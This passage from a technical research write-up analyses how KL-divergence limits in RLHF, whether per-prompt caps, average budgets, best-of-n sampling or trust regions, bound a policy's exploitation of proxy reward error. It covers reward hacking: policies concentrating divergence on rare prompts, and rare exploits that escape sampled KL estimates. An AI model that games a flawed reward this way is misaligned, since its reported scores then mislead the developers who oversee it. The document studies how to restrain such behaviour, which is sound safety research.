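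$$K^*(x)=\min\{\kappa,\ K_x(\lambda)\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the average of $K^*(x)$ is $K$. To see why, recall that $G_x$ is concave, so its graph lies below its tangent at $K^*(x)$. The slope of that tangent is $1/\lambda$ on prompts below the cap. On prompts at the cap it is at least $1/\lambda$, but no permitted policy can use more KL there. For every permitted $k$, therefore,

$$G_x(k)\ \le\ G_x(K^*(x))+\frac{k-K^*(x)}{\lambda}.$$

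Averaged over prompts, the last term is at most zero, because no permitted policy has an average KL above $K$. So no permitted policy exploits more error than $K^*$ does.

Each capped prompt has its own tilt strength $\lambda_x$, set so that the prompt uses exactly $\kappa$ nats. For Gaussian error, $\lambda_x = \sqrt{2\kappa}/\sigma_x$, so the tilt is weaker where the proxy is noisier, and the exploited error is $\sigma_x\sqrt{2\kappa}$. The table shows the running example under different caps, with an average budget of 2 nats and $\sigma_x$ equal to 1 on 99% of prompts and 10 on the rest.

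| Cap $\kappa$ | $K(x)$, ordinary prompts | $K(x)$, rare prompts | Exploited error, ordinary | Exploited error, rare | Average exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100.5 | 1.42 | 142 | 2.82 |
| 20 nats | 1.82 | 20 | 1.91 | 63 | 2.52 |
| 5 nats | 1.97 | 5 | 1.98 | 32 | 2.28 |
| 2 nats | 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 | 20 | 2.18 |

A 5-nat cap removes 95% of the KL on rare prompts but only 78% of the error, because Gaussian error grows with the square root of KL. The error on rare prompts falls by 110 points, but the average error across all prompts falls by only 0.54.

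If the developer lets training use the whole average budget, the KL that rare prompts lose under the cap goes to the ordinary ones, whose error rises from 1.42 to 1.98 points. If the developer instead keeps the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.71, its value without the cap, ordinary prompts stay at 1 nat, the average KL falls to about 1.04 nats, and the average error falls to 1.72 points.

The cap helps more when errors are exponential. In the earlier example with a 1-nat budget and error scales of 1 and 5, a 5-nat cap reduces the error on rare prompts from about 510 points to 35, and the average error from 5.35 to 2.42. An equal split gives an average of 2.23.

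Rare exploits are harder to stop, because $K(x)$ is itself an average over the responses to a prompt. Suppose the reference produces an exploit once in a million responses. A 5-nat cap prevents the policy from producing it every time, which would take 13.8 nats. But the policy can stay within the cap by producing it 41% of the time and otherwise behaving like the reference. Even a 2-nat cap allows it 18% of the time. The cap limits how often the exploit occurs but doesn't make it less severe.

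### Heavy tails across prompts and within them

With Gaussian error on every prompt, the average error under a cap is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma_x\sqrt{2\kappa}\big]=\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x].$$

An average KL budget alone limits the average error only if $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]$ is finite. With a cap on every prompt, a finite $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x]$ is enough. In the earlier example, where $\sigma_x$ exceeds $s$ with probability $s^{-1.5}$, the mean of $\sigma_x$ is 3, so a 5-nat cap limits the average error to $3\sqrt{10}\approx 9.5$ points whatever the average budget. If the 2-nat average budget also applies, the most exploitative split reaches 7.6 points, with 17% of prompts at the cap. Splitting the budget equally across prompts reaches 6 points.

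Limiting the KL on every prompt also works for exponential errors whose scales $b_x$ have no upper limit. At 5 nats the exploited error is about $7.1\,b_x$, so the average error is finite whenever the mean of $b_x$ is finite. If that mean is infinite, a cap can't help, because even a tiny KL, equal on every prompt, makes the average error infinite.

A cap offers no such protection when the error is heavy-tailed within a prompt, because the theorem of Kwa and colleagues holds at every positive KL. Tightening the cap from 5 nats to 0.1 would not affect the policy described earlier, which gained 15 points with 0.0003 nats. In a model with finitely many responses, the largest available error, rather than $\kappa$, limits the gain.

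Kwa and colleagues also think that if training held KL at a finite value, true reward would probably end up near the reference level. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how severe the exploits are. Making the exploits more severe raises the proxy reward, and the policy can keep its KL constant by exploiting less often or by giving up some quality. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, giving up quality lowers that reward far less than exploiting less often does. This argument about training incentives is informal, but it applies to a cap on one prompt as much as to a limit on the average.

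### Best-of-n sampling keeps KL low on every prompt

Best-of-$n$ sampling respects a per-prompt limit without any constraint in training. To derive the bound on its KL mentioned earlier, replace each score by its rank $u$, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference, and the largest of $n$ independent ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

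$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

since the second integral equals $-1/n$. If several ranks correspond to one response, merging them can only lower the divergence, by the data-processing inequality. The result is therefore an upper bound in general. Mroueh gives a version of this proof with exponential variables in place of ranks, and shows that the bound is exact when the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and no two responses share a score.

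In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL, and that the bound holds on every prompt separately. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses with different scores. The KL can't exceed $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is, while the formula grows without limit. They also found that the formula was loose for questions with few plausible answers, such as what the capital of France is.

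For open-ended prompts it is close to exact. If no response has a reference probability above $\delta$, the true KL is within $2n(n-1)\delta$ of the formula. For $n=16$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, the gap is at most 0.0005 nats. Best-of-16 therefore uses about

$$\log 16-\frac{15}{16}\approx 1.84\text{ nats}$$

on such prompts, whether the proxy is accurate or not, and less on prompts with only a few likely answers.

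If scores in the running example are pure Gaussian error, the optimal reinforcement learning policy with the same average KL of 1.84 nats instead has a KL of 0.92 nats on each ordinary prompt and 92 nats on each rare one.

| Method, average KL 1.84 nats | Error, ordinary prompts | Error, rare prompts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 1.93 |
| Optimal policy under a common KL penalty | 1.36 | 136 | 2.70 |

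Nearly all of the difference on rare prompts comes from how the KL budget is split across prompts, since no policy could reach more than 19.2 points there with 1.84 nats.

Best-of-$n$ also limits the effect of heavy-tailed errors within a prompt, which a KL cap does not, because best-of-$n$ can't multiply any response's probability by more than $n$. Mroueh uses the same order statistics to bound best-of-$n$'s chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, by $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected error is then at most $\sigma_x(n-1)/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or $2.7\,\sigma_x$ for $n=16$, for any error with finite variance. When the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, best-of-16 raises the expected error by 1.9 points. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a guarantee whose proxy-error term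 also depends only on $n$ and the mean squared error on the prompt.

So best-of-$n$ gives more protection than a KL cap of 1.84 nats would. Its main weakness is that the limit on how far any probability can rise also applies to good responses, which may be rare too.

### Prompts that need a large change

Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request only 1% of the time, and the developer wants the policy to refuse it every time. As with a rare exploit, the KL required depends only on how rare refusals are under the reference, so always refusing takes $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats.

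The earlier formula for raising an exploit's probability also gives the highest refusal rate under a smaller cap. That rate is about 36% with a 1-nat cap, 58% with a 2-nat cap, and 93% with a 4-nat cap. With the 2-nat cap, the model still complies with the dangerous request 42% of the time. Best-of-16 refuses 15% of the time, even with a perfect scorer, because it can refuse only when at least one of its 16 draws is a refusal. Refusing 99% of the time would take 459 draws.

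An average budget can easily accommodate this case. If 1% of prompts are dangerous requests of this kind, making refusal certain on all of them adds only 0.046 nats to the average. The policy can change a lot on a few prompts while barely raising the average, which is useful here but dangerous on prompts where the reward proxy is exploitable.

A cap can raise or lower true reward, depending on why scores vary on the prompts it restricts. The next table uses the same 2-nat average budget and the same Gaussian model, with quality unrelated to error, but the policy now tilts toward the proxy instead of the error. On ordinary prompts, true quality and proxy error both have a standard deviation of 1. On the rare 1% of prompts, one of them has a standard deviation of 10.

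| What varies most on rare prompts | Rise in true reward there, no cap | With a 5-nat cap | Average rise in true reward, no cap | With a 5-nat cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy error | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| True quality | 116 | 31 | 2.30 | 1.70 |

In the first row, the cap moves KL from prompts where the gain in score is mostly error to prompts where half of the variance in score reflects real quality, so average true reward rises by a fifth. In the second row, the cap blocks a large, real improvement, and average true reward falls by a quarter. Without a cap, proxy scores and KL are the same in both rows, so a developer can't tell from them which case applies.

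Real prompts also differ in how much KL they need. *Best-of-Tails* estimated how densely proxy scores cluster near the maximum for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and the estimates varied widely. In its model, the chance of scoring within a fraction $u$ of the maximum is $u^{1/h}$, where $h$ is the prompt's estimate. Restricting responses to the top tenth of the scale then takes 2.3 nats when $h=1$ but 23 nats when $h=0.1$, so a cap of 5 nats would allow that restriction on the first prompt but not on the second.

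An image-generation experiment directly compares a nearly equal split with ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training on a reward for following the prompt correctly. About four fifths of the 398 test prompts did not specify where objects should be. On those, using an off-the-shelf vision-language model to choose the best of 16 images from the original model was about as good as taking one image from the trained model. On the prompts that did specify positions, such as one object to the left of another, a single image from the trained model was correct for 92% of prompts, while a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52%.

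The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original model missed in 128 attempts. Given 1,024 attempts, the original solved only half of them. If the original succeeds on a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model needs 6.9 nats of KL to succeed every time, which a cap of 2 or 5 nats would rule out. But part of the trained model's apparent lead over best-of-16 was not real. Over all prompts, an automatic judge similar to the training reward measured a lead almost twice the 5.5 points that people measured in one check.

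Some training objectives deliberately allow larger changes on difficult prompts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training for pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They prove that the optimal policy is the one ordinary training would produce if the penalty coefficient on each prompt were

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}},$$

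where $p^*(x)$ is the success rate under the optimal policy. The penalty is therefore weak where success is rare and strong where it is common. With $k=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, a prompt that starts at 1% success reaches 24% and uses 0.57 nats. Ordinary training with the same $\beta$ would take it to 7% with 0.08 nats. A prompt that starts at 80% rises only to 81%, instead of 97%.

Matrenok and colleagues want this shift because ordinary training tends to make the model more reliable at problems it can already solve while narrowing the range of problems it can solve with repeated attempts. A tight uniform cap works against the shift because difficult prompts reach the cap first. But the benefit of the shift depends on the checker's accuracy. If most accepted answers to a difficult prompt are false positives, a weaker penalty on that prompt amplifies them too.

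When errors are Gaussian, a loose cap already gives most of the protection. In the running example, raising the cap from 2 nats to 5 lets the model always refuse and increases the error on rare prompts from 20 points to 32, still far below the 142 without a cap. Discrete exploits are a stronger reason for a tight cap. A 5-nat cap also lets the model always use any exploit with a reference probability above about 1 in 150, because KL depends on how rare a response was under the reference policy, not on whether it is good.

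Developers can reduce this conflict by changing the reference policy. Suppose supervised training on examples of refusals raises the refusal rate to 90% before reinforcement learning begins, and the developer measures KL from that model. Refusing every time then takes only 0.1 nats, which a cap of 1 or 2 nats would allow. However, the developer has to know in advance which large changes the model will need.

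## Enforcing a per-prompt limit during training

A cap of $K(x)\le\kappa$ on every prompt is hard to enforce because a training run samples only a few responses to each prompt, and each update changes parameters that all prompts share. In 2015, reinforcement learning researchers derived a similar limit on the KL divergence in every state and found it impractical to enforce.

### Maximum and average KL in trust region methods

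Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted updates that never make a policy worse. A *state* is what the policy has in front of it when it acts, which for a language model is the prompt and the tokens so far. Data from the old policy can show how much a new policy would gain in the states that the old one visited, but the new policy may visit different states. Their theorem allows for this by subtracting a penalty:

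$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $L$ is an estimate of $J$ that assumes the visited states do not change, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The constant $\epsilon$ is the largest *advantage*, which is the gap between an action's expected reward and the policy's average in the same state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, $C$ is 39,600, so a maximum KL of only 0.01 nats subtracts 396 from the bound.

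Schulman and colleagues note that such a large penalty would allow only tiny steps. They considered a hard limit on the maximum KL instead, but judged it impractical because it requires a constraint for every state. Their final algorithm, TRPO, limits the average KL over visited states.

Schulman and colleagues could compare the maximum and average KL limits only on a small problem, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. The policy learned somewhat more slowly under the maximum limit, and they concluded that the average limit has a similar effect. This is weak evidence about language models trained on a flawed proxy, because the reward in the cart problem was the real objective.

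*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) gives a theoretical reason why the average can be enough. A new policy reaches different states only by acting differently in states it already visits. If it acts differently only in rarely visited states, the states it visits can't change much overall. Achiam proves that this change is at most a constant times the average total variation distance between the two policies. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) The improvement bound then needs only the average divergence, multiplied by the largest expected advantage in any state. The bound still contains a maximum, but it is over advantages, which are bounded when rewards are.

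That argument does not solve the problem of proxy error, because it guarantees improvement only in the reward the algorithm maximizes, which here is the proxy. Achiam also proves a version for inaccurate advantage estimates, in which the average must weight each state's divergence by the largest estimation error in that state.

For a language model, we can treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action. Nothing happens after the action, so the terms for later states vanish. What remains is a limit on how much the proxy can overstate the improvement,

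$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,2\,c(x)\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(x)\,\big],$$

where $c(x)$ is the largest proxy error on the prompt and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(x)$ is the total variation distance there. Suppose $c(x)$ is 1 on 99% of prompts and 100 on the rest, and the average distance is 0.01. If the distance is the same on every prompt, the limit is 0.04 points. If the policy changes completely on the rare prompts and nowhere else, the limit is 2 points, fifty times as much. If the error has no upper bound on some prompts, there is no limit at all.

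### Limits measured from the previous policy

TRPO and its successors measure divergence from the policy before the latest update, not from a fixed reference policy, so small steps can add up quickly. If the error on a prompt is Gaussian and each update tilts the policy further in the same direction, $n$ updates of $\delta$ nats each move the policy $n^2\delta$ nats from its starting point. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats, the limit TRPO used per update, would therefore reach 100 nats, which is about what the most exploitative policy in the running example uses on rare prompts.

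RLHF often uses both kinds of limit. According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps each update close to the previous policy, and a separate penalty discourages distance from the reference. The limit on each update keeps training stable, but only the penalty restricts $K(x)$.

### Penalties that depend on the prompt

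The textbook way to enforce many constraints is to give each one its own multiplier. Each prompt then has its own penalty coefficient $\beta(x)$, and after estimating the KL on that prompt, the algorithm adjusts it:

$$\beta(x)\ \leftarrow\ \max\big\{0,\ \beta(x)+\eta\,(\hat K(x)-\kappa)\big\},$$

where $\hat K(x)$ is the estimate and $\eta$ is a step size. The coefficient rises while the prompt is over the cap and falls while it is under. In the running example with a 2-nat cap, it would settle at 0.5 on ordinary prompts and 5 on rare ones. If it settles, it bounds $K(x)$ itself, measured from the reference, on every training prompt.

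*ARES* (2025) describes a similar controller, which adjusts a multiplier using a moving average of estimated KL. A moving average for a single prompt would take a long time to become useful, because with 17,000 prompts and 32 in each update, a prompt comes up only about once every 530 updates. The shared parameters also keep changing in between. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning a multiplier for each prompt as tedious in the related setting of safety constraints. A new prompt has no multiplier, so nothing enforces the cap on it.

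A single penalty that rises faster than $K(x)$ avoids the bookkeeping. Suppose training subtracts $aK(x)^2/2$ instead of $\beta K(x)$. On a prompt with Gaussian error, the policy stops where another nat gains as much error as it adds in penalty:

$$\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{2K(x)}}=a\,K(x),\qquad\text{so}\quad K(x)\propto\sigma_x^{2/3}.$$

A prompt with ten times the error scale then gets 4.6 times the KL, rather than 100 times under the ordinary penalty. In the running example, with an average of 2 nats, rare prompts get 9 nats. Their error is 42 points, compared with 142 under the ordinary penalty and 20 under an equal split. A higher power of $K(x)$ would make the split more equal.

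Another option is a hinge penalty, which is zero up to the cap and adds $c$ points for every nat above it. A single coefficient can hold every prompt at the cap if $c$ is at least the largest multiplier any prompt needs. In the running example, $c=5$ is enough for a 2-nat cap. But if a few prompts had an error scale of 100, a coefficient of 5 would let them reach 200 nats. Choosing $c$ therefore requires some knowledge of how large the error scale is on the worst prompts. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of either the quadratic or the hinge penalty on per-prompt KL in a language model.

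### Estimating $K(x)$ from a few responses

Prompt-specific multipliers and convex penalties require an accurate KL estimate for each prompt, because they treat a prompt at 1 nat differently from one at 5 nats. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the estimate for any one prompt can be inaccurate, since errors average out over the batch.

Suppose that on some prompt the policy produces a particular exploit 5% of the time, where the reference would produce it with probability $e^{-100}$, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The true divergence is

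$$K(x)=0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{e^{-100}}+0.95\,\log 0.95\approx 4.8\text{ nats},$$

more than twice a 2-nat cap. Now estimate it by averaging the log-ratios of eight sampled responses. With probability 66%, none of the eight is the exploit. Every log-ratio is then $\log 0.95$, and the estimate is −0.05 nats, so the prompt seems to have no divergence at all. If one of the eight is the exploit, the estimate jumps to 12 nats. No sample of eight gives an estimate near 4.8.

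Training runs usually sample 8 or 16 responses per prompt, but it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, and about 1,800 to reduce the standard error to half a nat.

A convex penalty adds a bias. The expected square of an estimate is the true square plus the estimate's variance, so with eight responses the quadratic penalty would average 79 in units of $a/2$, instead of the correct 23. It would be almost zero most of the time and occasionally very large. Multiplying estimates from two independent halves of the sample removes the bias but not the noise.

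A natural precaution is to add a safety margin to the estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) do this for a limit on average harmfulness. During training, they add a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to the estimated harm. They then test the model on held-out prompts and return no model if it fails. They can use large samples because their limit is an average over all prompts. With eight responses to a single prompt, the margin would be zero when it is most needed. If the exploit is missing from the sample, all eight log-ratios are identical, so their standard deviation is zero.

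Amini and colleagues found that computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position is more reliable. The estimate can never be negative, and it includes tokens that the policy could have sampled but didn't. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) uses this estimator in training and reports that the extra computation is negligible, because it needs no additional pass through the policy.

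How much this helps depends on where in the response the divergence occurs. Suppose the exploit opens with a token that the reference gives probability $e^{-5}$, and the remaining 95 nats of improbability come later. A response without the exploit then shows 0.06 nats at the first position and nothing afterwards. The other 4.75 nats of the prompt's KL come from continuations that only 5% of responses reach.

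### Discarding responses that exceed a limit

Researchers have tested several stricter limits on tokens and whole responses, mostly to keep training stable. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) limits the KL at every token from the policy that generated the training data. Whenever an updated next-token distribution is too far from the old one, the method replaces it in the training loss with the closest distribution inside the limit. This improved success rates on mathematics problems by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points over PPO's usual clipping.

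The guarantee covers the replacement distributions, not the model's own. An extra loss term pulls the model toward the replacements, but the software drops the replacement step after training. Becker and colleagues also do not limit distance from a fixed reference.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proposes excluding a whole sampled response from the update if, at any token, the exact KL between the probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software exceeds a threshold. The two programs can assign different probabilities even with the same parameters, because of rounding and other implementation differences.

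They also prove that limiting the expected KL of the response cannot replace this check, since a context with a large KL adds almost nothing to the expectation if it is rare enough.

Li and colleagues point out that discarding responses does not move the policy back inside the limit. Their bound on training error requires the limit to hold in every context the policy could reach, so the bound is invalid whenever there are responses to discard. The share of accepted responses is therefore mainly a diagnostic, and they recommend keeping it above 70%. The bound is also loose. For responses of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL of $10^{-4}$ per token, it is 4.1, which is far below the 1,677 from earlier theory but still larger than the maximum reward of 1.

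In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method kept training stable on mathematics problems where PPO's clipping made the instability worse. A threshold on either the largest token KL or the average KL over the response was enough. When both thresholds were doubled, neither was enough alone, but using them together kept training stable.

A limit on the largest token KL also penalizes longer responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, about 95% of 500-token responses pass, but only about 37% of 10,000-token responses do.

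### Cumulative budgets along a response

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limit how divergence accumulates. A change to an early token affects the context of every later one, so their method, CPPO, applies a stricter limit near the start of a response. It also keeps a running total. Let $D_t$ be the total variation distance at token $t$ between the policy being trained and the one that generated the response, and let the weight $w_t$ fall from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. An update that would move the policy further away at token $t$ counts only if

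$$w_tD_t\ \le\ \min\Big\{\delta,\ \ \delta+\delta_b\sum_{j<t}w_j-\sum_{j<t}w_jD_j\Big\}.$$

The constant $\delta$ is the limit for a single token, and $\delta_b$ is the average the response may use per unit of weight. Once the earlier tokens have used more than this average, the limit for the next token tightens. Updates that move the policy closer to the older one are always kept.

The table gives average accuracy on three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, for four Qwen3 models. DPPO applies the same limit at every position. For each method, Mao and colleagues report the best checkpoint within the same number of training steps.

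| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| Trust Region Masking, largest token KL | 25.2% | 9.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
| Trust Region Masking, average token KL | 26.9% | 11.7% | 28.0% | 49.0% |
| CPPO | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |

In tests on the smallest models, the position weights and the running budget each helped when used alone. Shuffling the weights among positions lowered accuracy, so the order of the limits mattered, not just their variety.

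The cumulative budget grows with the length of the response, so it is not a fixed total. With the setting $\delta_b=0.015$ that Mao and colleagues used for one model, an 8,000-token response could accumulate a weighted distance of about 108. CPPO measures distance from the recent policy that generated the data. The experiments measured accuracy on problems with checkable answers, not exploitation of a flawed proxy.

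Both methods could instead compare the policy with a fixed reference and sum the KL over the response. A response whose total exceeded $\kappa$ would then no longer push the policy further from the reference. But removing an update doesn't pull the policy back, and updates from other prompts could still move it past the limit on this prompt. A working version would need a penalty or some other correction for prompts already over the limit.

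### Giving the policy its remaining budget

A limit built into the network holds on prompts outside the training set. Cohen and colleagues, who trained the teacher chatbot with a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, define the KL constraint in their theory as a maximum over everything the policy might observe. If the prompt counts as an observation, this constraint caps the KL from a fixed reference on each prompt.

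Suppose that at every position the software computes the exact KL between the distribution it is about to sample from and the reference, keeps that KL within what remains of the budget $\kappa$, and then subtracts it from the budget. The total along any response is then at most $\kappa$. By the chain rule, $K(x)$ is the expected value of that total, so it is also at most $\kappa$ on every prompt, and nothing has to be estimated from samples. This is stricter than a cap on $K(x)$, which would allow a large KL in a few continuations as long as the policy rarely reached them. The drawback is that the reference model must keep running alongside the policy after training.

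*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents that read their remaining budget in the text they receive after every turn. The budget limits resources such as tool calls or tokens, and training draws a new budget at random for each task so that one policy learns to work under many limits. The reward discourages agents from exceeding the budget but doesn't prevent it. A policy with a KL budget could likewise use its remaining budget to plan where to diverge, while the mixing step guarantees the limit.

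### Per-prompt constraints on safety cost

The closest experiment to a per-prompt KL cap limits harmfulness instead of KL. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains language models with a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harmfulness, where a cost above zero means a response is unsafe. The established method, Safe RLHF, requires only the average cost to be at most zero.

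In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. The very safe first response offsets the unsafe one, much as leaving the policy unchanged on some prompts allows a large change on others under an average KL budget.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5, which can reach zero only if every response is safe. Every response in a batch contributes to the helpfulness objective, and unsafe ones also contribute a penalty on their cost. All prompts share one penalty coefficient, which grows while violations continue, up to a fixed maximum. This is a hinge penalty like the one described above for KL, except that it applies to each response.

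| Model and training | Average cost | Unsafe responses, cost model | Unsafe responses, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 56.0% | 76.3% | |
| Average constraint (Safe RLHF) | −12.5 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| Constraint on every response (RePO) | −13.9 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.5 | 58.4% | 78.0% | |
| Average constraint (Safe RLHF) | −6.9 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
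| Constraint on every response (RePO) | −12.4 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF met its average constraint easily on both models, yet 9% and 23% of their responses were unsafe. RePO cut those shares by more than half without lowering helpfulness, but some responses were still unsafe, so it did not fully meet its strict constraint in practice. The cost model used in training also evaluated the responses in the third column. GPT-4 evaluated responses to a largely different set of prompts and rated far more of them unsafe, but it ranked the methods in the same order. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, so the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

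Pandit and colleagues object to such constraints, arguing that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their own method penalizes the average cost only when it exceeds a threshold, so it would apply no penalty in the two-prompt example.

The objection applies less to RePO than to a literal maximum. RePO penalizes the average size of the violations, so one extreme response matters only in proportion to how often it occurs. But a constraint on every response is more sensitive to mistakes in the cost model than a constraint on the average. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and Safe RLHF's cost model rates the reply as unsafe even though it suggests calling a locksmith. Low costs elsewhere can offset this false alarm under an average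 constraint, but under RePO every false alarm pushes the model away from a harmless answer.

KL has no false alarms of that kind, since the training software can calculate the log-ratio of any sampled response exactly. A direct counterpart of RePO could therefore penalize each response whose log-ratio exceeds $\kappa$, without estimating $K(x)$. In the earlier example, the exploit has a log-ratio of 97, so a single sample of it would exceed a limit of 2 by 95 nats. The penalty would still have no effect until the exploit was sampled.

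If the limit held for every response, no response could become more than $e^\kappa$ times as likely as under the reference. Best-of-$n$ sampling has this kind of bound, which is why it can withstand heavy-tailed error within a prompt, where a cap on $K(x)$ fails. But a per-response limit is far more restrictive than a cap on $K(x)$. With $\kappa=2$, a model that refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time could learn to refuse it at most 7.4% of the time, compared with 58% under a 2-nat cap on $K(x)$.

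## Guarantees for the worst prompt

A per-prompt cap limits how far a policy can move on each prompt, but the error it can exploit there still depends on the proxy. In the running example, a 2-nat cap allows 2 points of error on an ordinary prompt and 20 on a rare one. To guarantee that exploited error stays below some level on *every* prompt, a developer has to bound the largest value of $G_x(\kappa)$:

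$$\sup_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[e(x,y)]\ \le\ \sup_x G_x(\kappa)=\sup_x\,\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{\kappa+\psi_x(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

The supremum, written sup, is the largest value or, if there is no largest one, the smallest number that no value exceeds. Each prompt has its own best $\lambda$, because no shared budget links the prompts. For Gaussian error $G_x(\kappa)=\sigma_x\sqrt{2\kappa}$, so the bound is

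$$\sigma_{\max}\sqrt{2\kappa},\qquad \sigma_{\max}=\sup_x\sigma_x.$$

The bound for the worst prompt falls slowly as the KL cap tightens. In the running example, reducing it from 20 points to 5 requires lowering the cap from 2 nats to 0.125 on every prompt, ordinary or rare.

The supremum does not depend on how often a prompt appears, so one prompt with heavy-tailed error makes the bound infinite at every positive $\kappa$. The bound can also be infinite when every prompt has light tails. In the earlier example where $\sigma_x$ exceeds $s$ with probability $s^{-1.5}$, a 5-nat cap keeps the average error below 9.5 points, but no finite bound holds for every prompt.

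### A bound for any mix of prompts

Developers might want such a pessimistic bound because the prompts people send after release differ from those in training. Suppose the share of rare prompts rises from 1% to 30%. Under the most exploitative split of an average budget, the average error rises from 2.8 points to 43.5. The average KL rises from 2 nats to 31, so the policy exceeds the KL budget it was trained under. With a 2-nat cap on every prompt, the average KL stays at 2 nats and the average error rises from 2.2 points to 7.4.

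The average error over any mix of prompts is at most the error on the worst prompt, and it equals that error when the mix contains only that prompt. The worst prompt's error is therefore the smallest bound that holds for every mix.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* derives a bound that separates changes in the prompts from changes in the policy. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1. The reward model learns from prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho_{\text{label}}$ and responses drawn from the reference policy, and $L$ is its mean squared error on that data. After training, prompts come from $\rho$ and responses from the new policy. Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of a prompt–response pair in use divided by its probability in the reward model's data. Reweighting by $w$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

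$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[e]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w\,e]\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{L}.$$

The ratio $w$ is a ratio for the prompt times a ratio for the response. Replacing the response part by its largest value over prompts splits the first factor in two:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w^2]}\ \le\ \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}\!\left[\Big(\tfrac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\Big)^{2}\right]}}_{C_{\text{prompt}}}\ \times\ \underbrace{\sup_x\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{2}\right]}}_{C_{\text{pol}}}.$$

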